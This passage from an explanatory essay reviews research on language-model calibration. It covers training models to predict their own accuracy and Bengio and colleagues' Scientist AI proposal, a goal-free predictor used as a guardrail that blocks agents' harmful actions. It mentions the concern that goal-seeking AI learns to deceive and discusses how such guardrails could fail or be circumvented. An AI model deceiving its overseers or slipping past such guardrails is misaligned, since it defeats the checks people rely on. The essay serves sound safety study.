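Chen and colleagues recommend training on answers that someone has checked, to link confidence to the truth. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this kind of training on ten open models. They trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. The correlation between the models' confidence and this probability rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since the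 researchers asked the untrained models for a number but read the trained models' confidence from their internal activity.

The researchers then compared the trained confidence with the model's accuracy on the question and with its consistency, which is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly. If a model puts 97% on a wrong option, its accuracy is close to 0 and its consistency is close to 1. The table shows the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

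| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, similar to the training questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, on topics absent from training | 0.81 | 0.94 |

On the medical questions, the model was far too confident when it consistently chose the wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower. Most of the models showed the same pattern. For models trained on arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy on other arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine. Across all the tests, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

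Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns its accuracy on familiar topics much as an outside observer would, by observing how often it is right, but that on unfamiliar topics it can rely only on how settled its answer is. False beliefs can be as settled as true ones, so some errors may be impossible to detect from the model's internal state. The models they tested were small and answered without reasoning, so a model that works through a problem or checks a source may do better.

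Training on checked answers helps, but mainly on questions similar to the checked ones. This probably explains why Damani and colleagues' ECE was seven times higher on unfamiliar questions. It also limits how well such training can separate missing knowledge from ambiguous evidence. A model can waver between two answers because it lacks a fact or because it has all the facts and they are evenly balanced, and its answers are inconsistent in both cases. If a model has instead learned a falsehood firmly, its confidence shows no uncertainty even though it lacks the correct answer.

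### A system built around probabilities

Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different starting point in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They worry that AI systems trained to please people or achieve goals will learn to deceive, and that their confident answers will be impossible to trust. Their alternative, *Scientist AI*, would have no goals in the world and would only explain and predict. One part would generate theories θ to explain the data D and weigh them by how plausible they are. Another would answer questions by averaging over the theories:

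$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, \theta).$$

One proposed use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. Calibration is very important here because an estimate that is ten times too low would let dangerous actions through. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make such a system safer, since its answers would come closer to the correct average. More computing power may only help a system trained to maximize a reward find flaws in that reward.

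Unlike the methods above, this design represents both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two theories are equally plausible. For one action, the first theory gives no chance of harm and the second gives 20%. For another action, both give 10%. The average is 10% for both actions, but an experiment that ruled out one theory would change the first action's estimate to 0% or 20%. The guardrail in a 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looks for the most worrying theory that is still plausible, so it would treat the first action as more dangerous.

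This approach faces serious objections. Nobody can list all the theories that might explain the world, so a neural network would have to approximate the average, and its errors might be largest for the rare events that matter most. The answer also depends on how plausible each theory was before the data came in. If every theory the system considers is wrong in the same way, more data will make it more certain of the least bad one. Johnson and colleagues found that ensembles fail in a similar way, with all the networks converging on the same wrong answer. By Dawid's theorem, a system that followed the rules of probability exactly would be certain of its own long-run calibration, so people would have to check it from outside. No realistic record is long enough to do that for a harm that should happen once in a million actions.

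Others doubt that a system without goals would stay that way. If it can predict what an action will lead to, someone can ask it which action is most likely to make them rich, carry out the answer and ask again. Together they form an agent, even if the predictor alone is not one. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build agents directly. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail is partly a response to this, because it assumes that agents will exist. But the guardrail helps only if developers use it and if what the system counts as "serious harm" matches what they mean by the term.

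It is also unclear how training could make the spread over theories accurately reflect the system's ignorance. Bengs and colleagues showed that when each case has only one outcome, a score can reward the right average but not the right spread. Scientist AI would get its spread from its theories and their starting weights, so its split between ignorance and known ambiguity would be only as good as those assumptions. Pairs of independent outcomes could test that split on questions such as X-ray readings, where a second doctor can read the same scan, but a catastrophe has no second outcome to compare.
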